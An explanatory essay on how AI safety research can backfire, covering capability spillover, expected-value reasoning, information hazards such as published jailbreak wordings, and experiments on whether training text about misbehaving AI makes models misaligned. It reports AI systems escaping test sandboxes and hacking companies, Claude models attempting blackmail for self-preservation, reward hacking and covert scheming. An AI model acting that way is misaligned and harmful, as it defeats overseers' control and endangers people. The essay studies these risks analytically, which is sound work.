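# Downside risk in AI safety research: how a project meant to help can do harm, and how to judge it beforehand

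## Why safety research can do harm at all

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm and how to tell whether a given system would. Researchers do this work in universities, small non-profits, government institutes and the companies that build the systems. The harms they worry about range from a chatbot giving a stranger instructions for making a poison to a future system that pursues its own goals and that nobody can switch off.

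An AI safety project can leave the world worse off even when its researchers are careful and mean well. Its downside risk is the chance, judged before it starts, that it will have bad effects the researchers did not intend.

### The basic terms

Capabilities are what an AI system can do in general, such as reasoning, coding and planning, whether people use it well or badly. For example, a chatbot that can turn a shoebox of receipts into a correct tax return has a capability that chatbots lacked ten years ago.

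Alignment is the work of making a system do what people intend. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to cut the household phone bill and it cancels the contract. The assistant has done what the request literally said, but it has left the household without phone service, which the person didn't intend.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used alignment method that trains a model to give answers people prefer. The model writes two replies to the same request, and a person picks the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which replies people will like. Developers then train the first model to write replies that the second model scores highly.

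Most current AI systems are neural networks, very large collections of numbers that a training process adjusts until the outputs are right. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so researchers can't just read them. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a trained network and why it produces its outputs. For example, a photo app might label every cow in an album correctly, but researchers might find that it responds to green pasture, in which case it will probably miss a cow on a beach.

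An evaluation is a test of what a system can do or tends to do. For example, someone might ask a chatbot in fifty different wordings how to get into a neighbour's email account, and count how often it helps. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tests with a score, used to compare systems.

### Why safety and capabilities are hard to separate

Suppose a small firm asks a model to draft a reply to a supplier in under a hundred words, without mentioning the price. The model follows instructions poorly, so it writes three hundred words and mentions the price twice. Researchers then train it to follow instructions better.

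Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer to direct, because it obeys prohibitions and orders to stop. The same training also makes it a better product. More firms will pay for it, its developer can spend the money on a larger model, and other developers can copy the method. The researchers can't separate the gain in safety from the gain in usefulness. The model also becomes more obedient to anyone who uses it, including fraudsters.

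The overlap between safety and capabilities research varies by project. A filter that blocks requests for poison recipes adds little to what a model can do, but a method that makes a model reliable over long tasks adds a great deal. So we can't judge a project's side effects from the fact that it is called safety research.

Many people in the field consider faster progress in AI capabilities a harm because they expect ways to control powerful systems to take years to develop. The Center for AI Safety's August 2026 newsletter, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, makes this argument about the computer security needed to contain such systems. Others do not consider faster progress a harm. In October 2026, the Center's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reported that President Trump, one of those who disagree, had said he would do nothing to "stifle" the technology.

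### How one programme asks the question

AI Safety Camp is an online research programme in which small teams spend three months on a project proposed by one member, the project lead. In September 2025, Robert Kralisch, one of the organisers, put out the call for the January to April 2026 edition. The organisers had no money for stipends then, so leads were expected to work at least ten hours a week unpaid.

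The organisers judge a proposal on how its success would make the world safer, whether a remote team could carry out the plan in three months, and whether the lead has the skill and the time. They also consider the project's downside risks and ask for a plan to reduce them. According to the call, the most common risk of this kind is accelerating capabilities, and the organisers turn down any project that they think "will enhance capabilities more than safety".

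This comparison is fairly permissive, since a proposal that would advance capabilities somewhat can still be accepted if the organisers expect it to advance safety more. The call gives no common unit for measuring the two, so the organisers must rely on their own judgement. They have stated that future AI should be reasonably safe or not be built at all, and they welcome projects that aim to pause or stop development. Someone who sees little harm in acceleration would set a different threshold for accepting proposals.

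The organisers promised everyone who applied on time at least one call to discuss their proposal. They judged the refined version, which was due three weeks after the first, so an applicant whose first draft carried an obvious risk of spillover could redesign the project before the decision.

AI Safety Camp stated the rule in the same words in its call for the 2025 camp. Another round is under way in late 2026, with applications to join teams open from 13 to 29 November, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), an online directory of routes into the field. In the fundraising appeal for its twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp promises to examine the research assumptions behind each application more rigorously. The appeal does not mention downside risk, so it is unclear whether the rejection rule carries over.

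### A disputed balance

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether the field as a whole has done more good than harm. In June 2026, a contributor to an online AI safety forum compiled a list of ways safety efforts could backfire because they knew of no good existing list.

Much of the list concerns politics. Bad regulation can make matters worse, and activists can turn people against their cause. Concentrating control over AI raises the risk of authoritarian rule, while spreading it widely raises the risk of misuse. The list also includes the risk that attempts to control AI systems could make them adversaries, or could wrong them if they turn out to have moral standing. Misleading or weak safety work can give people a false sense of security. The field's growth could also make its reasoning less honest and careful.

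Safety research can also accelerate AI development, either directly through technical results or indirectly through the people it trains, the money it attracts and the attention it draws to AI. According to the contributor, safety activity helped, to varying extents, to bring about the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which now build some of the most capable systems. By this reasoning, even a project with no technical content can speed up AI development. For example, AI Safety Camp's 2026 edition included a plan for a channel of short videos about the danger of losing control of AI. The videos could win support for caution, but they could also persuade viewers to invest in AI.

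The contributor left out some familiar worries as implausible. One is that stories about AI doom in the training data teach models to act them out, but the contributor argues that later stages of training strongly discourage such imitation. Another is that safety researchers will lose credibility if disaster doesn't happen, but the contributor replies that few of them now predict it with much confidence. A reader suggested adding a risk known from computer security. Protective software often runs with high privileges and has a long record of introducing vulnerabilities, and tools for controlling AI may do the same.

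The contributor estimates a 60% chance or so that the field has, so far, made the world better overall than it would have been without it, but warns that this is not a carefully considered view and could easily change. The estimate is worth little as a measurement, but it does show that someone who thinks safety work has probably helped can still see about a 40% chance that it has not.

### Karnofsky's odds

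The same list quotes a gloomier estimate from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. The quote comes from *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2025, and the context changes the quote's meaning.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether a person could be about 60/40 confident that a well-defined safety project does good, or closer to 51/49. Karnofsky said the odds were worse than 51/49, though slightly above even. He meant the effect on humanity's future over billions of years, which is what draws many people to this work. When Wiblin suggested 60/40 for how things will look in twenty to fifty years, Karnofsky broadly agreed that the odds become more reasonable as the aim gets smaller. Wiblin added that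 most of the work will probably make no difference, so his odds apply only to the part that does.

Karnofsky's example was research on detecting and stopping secret scheming by an AI system against its users. Such a project could draw researchers away from another approach. If the favoured method fails and the neglected one would have worked, the project has done great damage, even though nobody was careless. The method could also work fairly well, leading people to think the problem is solved and move on too early. Wiblin suggested a third possibility, that the method works and a small group uses its firm control over an AI system to seize power.

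More generally, Karnofsky worries about both AI systems and the wrong humans taking over the world, and steps against one danger often make the other worse. He argues that almost anything people do in AI also affects policy. Even alignment research does, he says, because politicians will respond to how solvable the problem looks. Each time he reconsiders an intervention, he finds new reasons for and against it.

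Karnofsky calls AI safety a great cause to work in, despite odds so close to even. A toy calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose the effects a researcher can foresee add up to one unit of good, and the unforeseeable effects add or subtract a random amount that follows a bell curve centred on zero, so they are as likely to help as to hurt. If the standard deviation of that random amount, roughly its typical size, is four units, the project has a 60% chance of doing good overall. If it is forty units, the chance drops to 51%. The average effect is one unit of good in both cases. Near-even odds may therefore mean only that the unforeseeable effects are very large compared with the foreseeable ones.

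The calculation assumes the researcher is right about the foreseeable effects, and Karnofsky's doubts are more serious here. He thinks people will always tend to overestimate how robustly good their actions are. If the supposed unit of good is really a unit of harm, the chances of doing good fall to 40% and 49%, and the average effect is a loss. Care before a project starts can't reveal what will happen over a billion years, but it can correct a mistake about the foreseeable effects.

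Much of what Karnofsky and the forum contributor raise, such as the balance of power between governments or the moral standing of future machines, lies beyond what someone planning a single study can usefully estimate. Five kinds of harm lie closer to hand:

- Dangerous knowledge, as when researchers publish a true finding that helps someone do damage, for instance a reliable way round a model's safeguards.
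- Capability spillover, as when a method that its authors developed for safety makes AI systems more capable in general.
- Accidents during tests. In the summer of 2026, as the Center for AI Safety reported, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and hacked outside companies.
- Misuse of working methods, since a technique that makes a model obey reliably will serve whoever gives the orders.
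- False assurance, when a test or a partial fix leads people to trust a system more than they should.

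## The difference between failing and causing harm

A project that fails is different from one that causes any of these five harms. Research often fails, and usually the only people worse off are the ones who spent a few months on it. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* gives the example of a novel that nobody wants to publish, which at worst has wasted some of its writer's time.

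AI Safety Camp asks people who propose projects to distinguish between failing and causing harm. Under "Risks and downsides (externalities)" in its proposal template, applicants discuss whether the project could be net negative for the world, for instance by spreading dangerous information or advancing AI capabilities. The risk that a step proves harder than expected and the team misses its goal belongs under planning, along with a backup plan. The organisers write that a project has no downside risk "if the worst that can realistically happen, is that you don't do anything". They expect this to be true of some projects but not others.

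Suppose a team spends three months trying to find where a small language model stores the names of capital cities, and finds nothing. The project has failed. If the team also released a tool that makes large models cheaper to train, the project has also had a bad effect, at least in the view of people who want AI progress to slow down.

### The terms, and a map of effects

- A failure is a project that misses its goal and costs only the time and money that went into it.
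- A downside effect is a bad effect that the researchers did not intend and that has actually happened.
- Downside risk is then the chance, beforehand, of such an effect.
- A project is net negative if, counting all its effects, the world is worse than it would have been without it.

In 2020, Michael Aird of the research group Convergence Analysis mapped how some of these terms relate. He sorts effects by whether they are positive or negative and by whether the person acting intended them. Whoever is judging the action decides what counts as positive, so deaths in a terrorist attack are a negative effect even though the terrorists wanted them. Downside effects are the negative, unintended ones, and downside risks are possible effects of that kind.

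A single action can have many different effects, some intended and some not. Someone who becomes an AI safety researcher may intend to make AI safer and to donate part of a good salary. They may also have interesting conversations they hadn't planned on and publish an insight that makes AI systems more capable.

A downside effect is unintended, but it can be foreseen. A researcher may know that a method will make models more capable and publish it anyway for the sake of safety. The gain in capabilities is still a downside effect, because it wasn't the reason for publishing. Aird concedes that the label becomes debatable when the bad effect is certain, or when the good effect depends on it. The label matters little to someone deciding whether to run a project, since a harm does the same damage whether or not anyone foresaw it.

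### Bad in part and bad on balance

AI Safety Camp's template includes a question about whether a project has any potential downsides, then rephrases it as the risk that the project is net negative. These are different questions, because a project can easily have a bad effect and still be good on balance. For example, a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent may also block help with some pupils' chemistry homework, but most people would still want the filter.

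Whether a project failed or caused harm depends on the baseline, which is what would have happened without it. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with a first-year medical student who gives first aid to an injured pedestrian. A passer-by who was about to call an ambulance sees that someone has taken charge and doesn't call. The student did some good compared with no help at all, but the pedestrian got worse care than if the student hadn't stepped in.

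A safety method doesn't do harm merely because it leaves some danger in place. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) considers the similar case of a patient who comes out of a successful operation in less than perfect health. Using perfect health as the baseline would imply that the surgeon harmed the patient, which seems wrong when no better outcome was possible.

The world just before a project starts is also a poor baseline, because other people keep working. Suppose a team publishes a training method in March that a company would otherwise have published in May. The team is responsible for making the method available two months earlier, but models trained with it in June are not evidence of harm, since developers would have had the method by then anyway.

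### A worked example

Suppose a team thinks its project has a 25% chance of success, a 70% chance of failure and a 5% chance of serious harm. With the baseline as zero, it values success at +20, failure at −1 and harm at −60. These numbers are only an illustration. To get the expected value, the team multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results:

0.25 × 20 − 0.70 × 1 − 0.05 × 60 = 5 − 0.7 − 3 = +1.3

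The expected value is the average result the team would get if it ran a great many projects like this one. Any single project ends at +20, −1 or −60. "Net negative" can therefore mean either that the expected value is below zero before the project starts or that the actual result is below zero once it ends. These can differ, because a project that was worth running can still end at −60 and a reckless one can turn out well.

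Now suppose the team's estimates are slightly off.

| | Success (+20) | Failure (−1) | Harm (−60) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 25% | 70% | 5% | +1.3 |
| Three points move from failure to harm | 25% | 67% | 8% | −0.47 |
| Three points move from success to failure | 22% | 73% | 5% | +0.67 |

If the chance of harm is three percentage points higher than estimated, a project that looked worthwhile is not. If instead the chance of success is three points lower and the chance of plain failure three points higher, the project is only less attractive. Even a six-point error of that kind leaves the expected value just above zero, at +0.04. If the chance of success stays the same, the project stops being worthwhile once the chance of harm rises from 5% to about 7.2%, and few people could reliably tell those two chances apart.

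The lesson depends on how large the harm is relative to success. If harm were only −10, moving three percentage points of probability from failure to harm would lower the expected value by 0.27, while moving them from success to failure would still lower it by 0.63. The team would then do better to spend its time checking whether the project can succeed. With these values for success and failure, errors about the chance of harm matter more once harm is worse than −22.

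The same distinction helps in weighing criticism from colleagues. 80,000 Hours advises people not to worry much if others think a project won't achieve anything, particularly if those others haven't thought about it for long. But it advises against going ahead if a significant minority of informed people expect the project to do significant harm.

### Cases that are hard to classify

Some projects fail and do harm at the same time. Dalton and Vollmer (2018), in a conference talk on accidental harm, mention Scared Straight, an American programme that took young people into prisons to frighten them away from crime. Evaluations found that it increased crime. An applicant who saw this only as a missed goal would put it under planning and overlook the damage. It's safer to ask what else happens if a project misses its goal. For example, a lie detector for AI systems that doesn't work is only a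 failure while nobody uses it, but it does harm if a company trusts it and releases a deceptive system.

Success can also cause harm, as with the model that follows instructions better and is therefore more useful to fraudsters. In such cases, better work makes both success and harm more likely. The worked example treats the two as separate outcomes, so there a more skilful team might expect more success and less harm.

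A project whose only bad effect is to take money and people from better work is harder to classify as a failure or a harm, but 80,000 Hours counts it as making things worse. The danger is greater if the founders are unusually good at selling the project, if they exaggerate its impact, or if the money and people would have gone to something good anyway. Just announcing a project can also discourage others from starting similar ones. 80,000 Hours believes its own plan to research careers delayed similar projects by others in its community.

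Dalton and Vollmer list these effects separately, as opportunity costs, and disagree a little about how much to worry. Dalton points out that funders and potential recruits also judge whether a project is a good idea, which provides a check. Vollmer mostly agrees but thinks very persuasive founders should still worry, since they can win support for projects that don't deserve it. Dalton and Vollmer also point out that trying something can produce information about what works, which many other people can use. A failed project that the team writes up properly may therefore be worth more than the −1 in the example.

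A reader of *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026), the forum list behind the 60% estimate, made the same complaint about AI safety as a whole, suggesting that the field may have drawn talent and money away from more valuable things. Schmied agreed that this was a factor but doubted it was a major one, because AI seems so important. That reply may hold for the field, but it doesn't help much in judging a single project, which usually competes with other AI safety projects for the same funds.

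Suppose that, in the worked example, a more careful team would otherwise have got the grant and run the same project with a 25% chance of success but only a 1% chance of harm. The careful team's version has an expected value of +3.66. Compared with that, the original project leaves the world 2.36 worse on average, even though its direct effects are good on average. If the grant would otherwise have gone to something ordinary, the original project's expected value is still +1.3.

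Strictly speaking, even a plain failure leaves the world slightly below the baseline, because the team could have spent its time on something else. The −1 represents this loss. It seems reasonable to call it failure when the alternative was ordinary and harm when the project displaced something clearly better.

### Harming a few people while helping many

A project may also be good on balance and still leave some people worse off. Suppose researchers publish real scam conversations so that developers can train models to spot fraud. Thousands of people avoid being cheated, but neighbours recognise a few of the victims from the published conversations.

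*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows why an average can hide the difference between failing and causing harm. In its example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. A gentle treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A drastic treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive. But the gentle treatment kills no one, while half of those killed by the drastic one, a tenth of all patients, would have lived without it. Doctors prefer the gentle treatment, but average survival alone gives them no reason to.

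Richens and colleagues therefore measure harm and benefit separately. The drastic treatment saves 40% of patients who would otherwise have died and kills 10% who would otherwise have lived. The gentle one saves 30% and kills none. Expected value depends only on the difference between benefit and harm, which is 30 percentage points for both treatments.

Simply minimising the number of people who lose out doesn't work well either. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct a case with three options for patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made them ill. They rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

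- With no treatment, one sixth of the patients die (1) and the rest stay as they are (4).
- With strong antibiotics, half develop a highly drug-resistant form (2) and half recover with side effects (5).
- With weak antibiotics, five sixths develop a less resistant form (3) and one sixth recover without side effects (6).

At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on nothing. A doctor who switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose will end up prescribing weak antibiotics, which leave most patients worse off than no treatment. The average rank is 3.5 for every option, so comparing expected values, the approach Sawant and Stensrud favour, does not produce this cycle.

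The circle arises because a head count ignores how much each person gains or loses. Richens and colleagues account for the size of each loss. As long as they compare every option with the same baseline, each option gets a single score, and ranking by score can't produce a circle. So the tuberculosis case is a good reason not to count heads, but it doesn't show that harm to individuals deserves no extra weight.

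### Four attitudes to downside risk

*Good and bad ways to think about downside risks* (Aird, 2020) describes four attitudes that Aird and his colleagues had noticed in people trying to do good. Its main example is a researcher deciding whether to give a journalist an interview about AI safety, but the attitudes apply equally to the worked example.

An unconcerned team is excited about its project and leaves possible harm out of its estimate, so it gets 5 − 0.7 = +4.3 and goes ahead. If the chance of harm rises to 8% and the chance of failure falls by the same amount, the team's estimate rises slightly, to +4.33, because it still leaves out the harm. People with this attitude worry that thinking about every risk would paralyse them. Aird replies that they can skip thinking about risks for routine actions, make a quick check for most others, and think at length only when a lot is at stake.

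A harm-avoiding team drops the project because it might do damage. The team would drop it even if the chance of harm were 0.5% rather than 5%, although the expected value would then be about +4. Aird objects that every choice has side effects, including doing nothing. A researcher who turns down the interview may leave it to someone less qualified. But Aird assumes his readers judge actions mainly by their consequences. Someone who thinks causing harm is worse than letting it happen has a reason to avoid causing it that his objection doesn't answer.

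Compliance means assessing the risks because a responsible person is supposed to. A compliant team may do the sum correctly, get +1.3 and go ahead, and Aird sees nothing necessarily wrong with that. But he worries that if caution feels like a chore that gets in the way of the real work, people will assess risks too rarely and too superficially. In the worked example, a team that privately believes the chance of harm is 8% can turn −0.47 into +1.3 just by writing down 5%, and a risk section on a form can't prevent that by itself.

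Aird recommends the pure expected value attitude, which treats avoiding harm as part of doing good. A team that takes this view runs the project if the chance of harm is 5% and drops it if the chance is 8%. It also looks for a better version. A design change that halved the chance of harm to 2.5% but lowered the chance of success by two percentage points would raise the expected value to about +2.4. AI Safety Camp's rule against projects that advance capabilities more than safety is similar in that it also compares good effects with bad ones.

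Deciding by expected value alone relies on estimates that are often wrong. When the possible benefits and harms are both large, the decision depends on details that nobody knows well. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to rule out options that might do great damage if they have others that wouldn't, and then pick the most promising of the rest. By that advice, the team should drop the project even at an expected value of +1.3 if it has a decent alternative that doesn't risk the −60.

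People also tend to choose projects they have overestimated. Suppose a researcher has seven ideas, each truly worth −1, and misjudges their values by evenly spaced amounts from −3 to +3. Two of the seven will look worthwhile, and the researcher will probably choose one of those. Researchers should lower their estimates to allow for this, as a defender of expected value could point out, but it is hard to know by how much.

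Another objection is that pure expected value treats a certain gain of 1.3 as no better than a gamble that ends at −60 one time in twenty. Richens and colleagues offer a middle position, in which a decision-maker gives harm more weight than an equal benefit. If the team counts serious harm at one and a half times its size, the sum becomes 5 − 0.7 − 4.5 = −0.2, and the team drops the project. Any weight above about 1.43 changes the decision, so a moderate aversion to harm is enough.

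## Information hazards: when true knowledge is dangerous to spread

The −60 in the worked example could stand for many kinds of harm. One kind can happen without any accident or mistake, when researchers publish something true and someone uses it to do damage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this risk in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines an information hazard, or infohazard, as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm".

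*What are information hazards?*, a 2020 explainer from Convergence Analysis, stresses that an information hazard is a risk, so it can exist even if nobody ever misuses the finding. This makes it one kind of downside risk. The explainer's author adds in the comments that publishing hazardous information can still do more good than harm. The explainer also advises against applying the label to a whole field, such as biology. If there is no specific reason to expect harm, "potential information hazard" is the better term.

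Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious these hazards are. He thinks the best response is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms. He considers the possibility that studying catastrophic risks does more harm than good, since people who get a good idea want to share it, but he likes to believe that such work reduces the risks on balance.

### Four types that matter for safety projects

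A data hazard is a risk that comes from spreading specific details. Suppose a team publishes the 500 wordings it found most successful at getting past chatbots' safeguards, so that developers can fix the weaknesses. Anyone can copy the list and use it immediately, without understanding why the wordings work.

An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. If the team withholds the 500 wordings but explains the principle behind them, a skilled reader can work out the rest. Bostrom points out that merely showing something is possible can make others more likely to succeed at it, because they no longer have to wonder whether the effort is hopeless.

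An attention hazard can arise even when all the information is already public. Suppose the literature describes 200 ways to get around a safeguard, four of which still work, and each takes a week to try. Someone who tries them in random order will need about forty weeks, on average, to find one that works. A survey that lists those four first, so that developers fix them first, cuts the search to a week. Bostrom concludes that the better defenders focus on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their work may be to an attacker. Clumsy secrecy can have the same effect, because a paper with one section blacked out shows readers where to look.

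A template hazard comes from an example that others can imitate, such as a way of organising work. Suppose a safety group describes how it runs its tests, with one set of AI agents proposing attacks, another trying them and a third improving the ones that nearly worked. Even if the description contained no attack and no new technical idea, a criminal group could copy the arrangement.

A single paper can pose all four hazards, and fixing one may leave the others in place. Deleting the 500 wordings removes the data hazard, but readers can still learn the principle.

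### How spillover and dual use differ from information hazards

A capability spillover can happen even if nothing is published. Suppose a company's safety team finds a training method that stops a model from inventing facts and also makes it better at research. If the company uses the method in its next model and tells nobody outside, general capabilities rise without the knowledge spreading. The file of 500 wordings is the reverse case, since it helps people misuse chatbots without making any chatbot more capable.

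A published training method can be both a spillover and an information hazard. Much of this overlap falls under what Bostrom calls a development hazard, in which progress in a field leads to new capabilities with bad consequences.

Dual use is a property of a result or method, while the information hazard it poses depends on who might get hold of it, what they already know and what they want. For example, a technique for finding and deleting a model's knowledge of poisons might also help someone strengthen that knowledge. The technique is dual-use whether or not it is published, but the information hazard is much smaller if it is kept private.

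People often don't make this distinction in everyday use. The reference page *Information Hazards* on the online forum LessWrong, for example, applies the term to the information itself rather than to the risk of spreading it. This shorthand is convenient, but it suggests that a finding is either hazardous or harmless, when the same finding may be safe to share with ten developers and unsafe to post online.

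### A benchmark of dangerous knowledge

Developers need to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to measure this with several thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Developers can also use the questions to test unlearning, which means making a trained model lose selected knowledge.

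A public benchmark that tests for dangerous knowledge could help people learn it, because the benchmark includes the correct answers. Li and colleagues therefore filtered out sensitive material before releasing the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Its public questions cover knowledge related to weapons work, as a proxy for knowledge that would be too dangerous to publish.

The filter reduces the data hazard. Some attention hazard remains, because readers can see which subjects the experts thought worth testing, although a broad subject heading reveals little. The benchmark therefore fits Bostrom's definition, but releasing it wasn't necessarily a mistake, because without a shared test developers would find it harder to compare models or check each other's claims.

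The filter also makes the test less direct. If an unlearning method lowers a model's score to the level of guessing, the model may still know some of what the researchers left out, and a developer who treats the low score as proof of safety will be falsely reassured. A team that builds such a benchmark has to balance the risk of spreading dangerous knowledge against the risk of false reassurance. It can ease the problem by keeping a second, private set of questions for developers it trusts.

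### A warning about a named model

Suppose a testing institute reports that a particular model, which anyone can rent, can now break into well-protected company networks. The report contains no method or other dangerous data, but attackers who were choosing among thirty models now know which one to pay for. This is an attention hazard. There is also an idea hazard, because other developers learn that a model can reach this level.

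How much harm the warning does depends on how soon attackers would have learned the same thing without it. If they would have found out within a week by trying the model themselves, the report brings the danger forward by a week at most. The report also informs network owners, who may need it more because they have no reason to test thirty models themselves. Bostrom notes that ignorance also has dangers, often greater than those of knowledge.

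The balance changes if only the developer's staff can use the model. Attackers then can't act on the report without stealing the model or getting inside help, but the report may still encourage rival developers to catch up. The effect of published test results on developers is a larger subject that belongs with evaluations.

### Writing about misaligned AI

Developers train language models on internet text, including novels about murderous machines and research papers about deceptive ones. If models learn from this text how an AI is expected to behave, writing about harmful AI behaviour may make it more likely. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against what people intend.

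The forum contributor who gave the 60% estimate dismissed this worry, arguing that later training strongly discourages such imitation. To test that argument, researchers need to separate the stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. Midtraining continues this with a smaller, selected collection. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or teaches it to solve problems, for instance with RLHF.

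Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a fairly small model from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first used ordinary text. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining text. For the third, they kept the ordinary text and mixed in about 1% invented documents in which AI systems misbehave. The fourth got the same amount of invented text about AI systems behaving well.

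The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, the model could design its successor to follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the invented documents dealt with situations like the ones they described. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching invented documents.

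| Training text | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, unmatched questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about misbehaving AI had only a small effect. They raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% in the situations they described, and did not raise it in others. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the increase is little evidence that the model had bad aims of its own.

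Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, which suggests that ordinary text about AI makes models somewhat worse. But the filter removed cheerful and neutral text as well as gloomy text, and science fiction as well as safety research, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from safety researchers' writing. Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once, because a single run took about 20,000 hours on an expensive chip, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

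All four versions then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action on 34% of the matched questions, against 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. However, when they added the documents about misbehaving AI only during midtraining or just after it, they found increases in misalignment that survived post-training.

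### Whether later training outweighs the effect

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, 2026) describes preliminary experiments with the same invented documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in reasoning, mainly on mathematics and code.

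On the questions written by Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. The gaps mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversations, both models trained on extra documents did at least as well as the one that wasn't. The model trained on documents about misbehaving AI did better than the one trained on documents about good behaviour on one benchmark of concern for human well-being, but worse in a test of whether it would blackmail someone. In tasks that required taking actions, the models' average scores did not differ significantly.

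This supports the view that later training outweighs the effect, even though the OpenAI researchers deliberately left out safety training, the part of later training that should discourage misbehaviour most. They caution that they tested only one kind of document, that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that models may behave well because they detect that they are being tested.

A more indirect experiment shows how little later training it can take to change a model's behaviour. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used an invented trading game in which a model assigns crews to voyages. They midtrained the model on 190 million tokens about a charter of rules for choosing crews fairly, then gave it 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter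 90% of the time. They then repeated the last step with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. This time the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

The game has nothing to do with stories about dangerous AI, and the researchers ran most conditions only once. If the result carries over, people who write about misalignment can worry somewhat less, since a little later training could erase the influence of their work. But it could also erase the influence of stories about good behaviour that people add in the hope of making models safe.

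Other evidence suggests a lasting influence. Baines and colleagues note that studies in 2025 used invented documents to plant beliefs in models. They also cite a 2026 Anthropic study in which documents about the company's principles for its models improved behaviour in unfamiliar tests, with effects that could last through reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's Claude models tried to blackmail people in tests, and The Next Web (2026) reported in May 2026 that the company traced this behavior to internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*, Anthropic said later versions stopped attempting blackmail after it changed the training. A developer's belief about the cause is weaker evidence than a comparison of models trained with and without the text.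 The later improvement fits the view that developers can train the effect away.

The influence of documents is also hard to predict. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. Models that learn to cheat can start misbehaving in other ways. Jose and Stastny added documents that presented such cheating as acceptable, hoping to break this link. The models spoke more favourably of cheating, but they still became broadly misaligned once they learned to cheat. They conclude that added documents can reliably create new associations but have unpredictable effects on existing ones. If so, a new idea about how an AI might misbehave could influence models more than another story about a robot uprising.

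Geodesic Research, the group behind the experiment by Tice and colleagues, now suspects that the most critical source of misalignment may be the long reinforcement learning that developers use to build capabilities. The group still works on pretraining but calls it "not a one-size-fits-all solution".

The risk from a single author's paper looks very small. The filter in the first experiment removed about 46.5 billion tokens from pretraining, and a 10,000-word paper has roughly 13,000 tokens, or about one part in 3.6 million of that. If every token contributed equally to the 14-point gap between the ordinary and filtered models, the paper would account for about four millionths of a percentage point. This assumption is crude, because people copy popular texts many times and text that comes late in training seems to count for more. But even if the estimate were a thousand times too low, the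 effect would be only about four thousandths of a percentage point.

Releasing a large dataset is different from publishing a paper. Tice and colleagues released their invented documents, including about 5.5 billion tokens on misbehaving AI, as much text as 420,000 papers. They considered that someone might use the method to make a model worse, but argued that the effect was modest and that there were easier ways to do it. The release also let OpenAI test the finding on another model within months.

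Staying silent about misalignment may not be a good remedy. In *Alignment Pretraining*, training on documents about well-behaved AI, many of which describe a system considering a bad action and rejecting it, worked much better than filtering the subject out. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter guessed that filtering would make models more aligned at first but would also cause misalignment in less direct ways.

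### Does the information have to be true?

Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so it excludes novels about evil machines and the documents in these experiments, which the researchers made up. A genuine report of a deceptive model would count, although a model in training might respond to genuine and made-up accounts in the same way.

This is a good reason to think the definition is too narrow. Stories, myths and mistaken theories change what people do, and a definition that excludes them can make people focus on technical instructions, as if nothing else were dangerous. It is also hard to separate true information from false. One reader of the explainer by Convergence Analysis remarked that it is unclear what counts as true when a prophecy may fulfil itself. For example, a prediction that future AI systems will resist being switched off is neither true nor false of any system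 today, but if developers train systems on it, that might help make it true.

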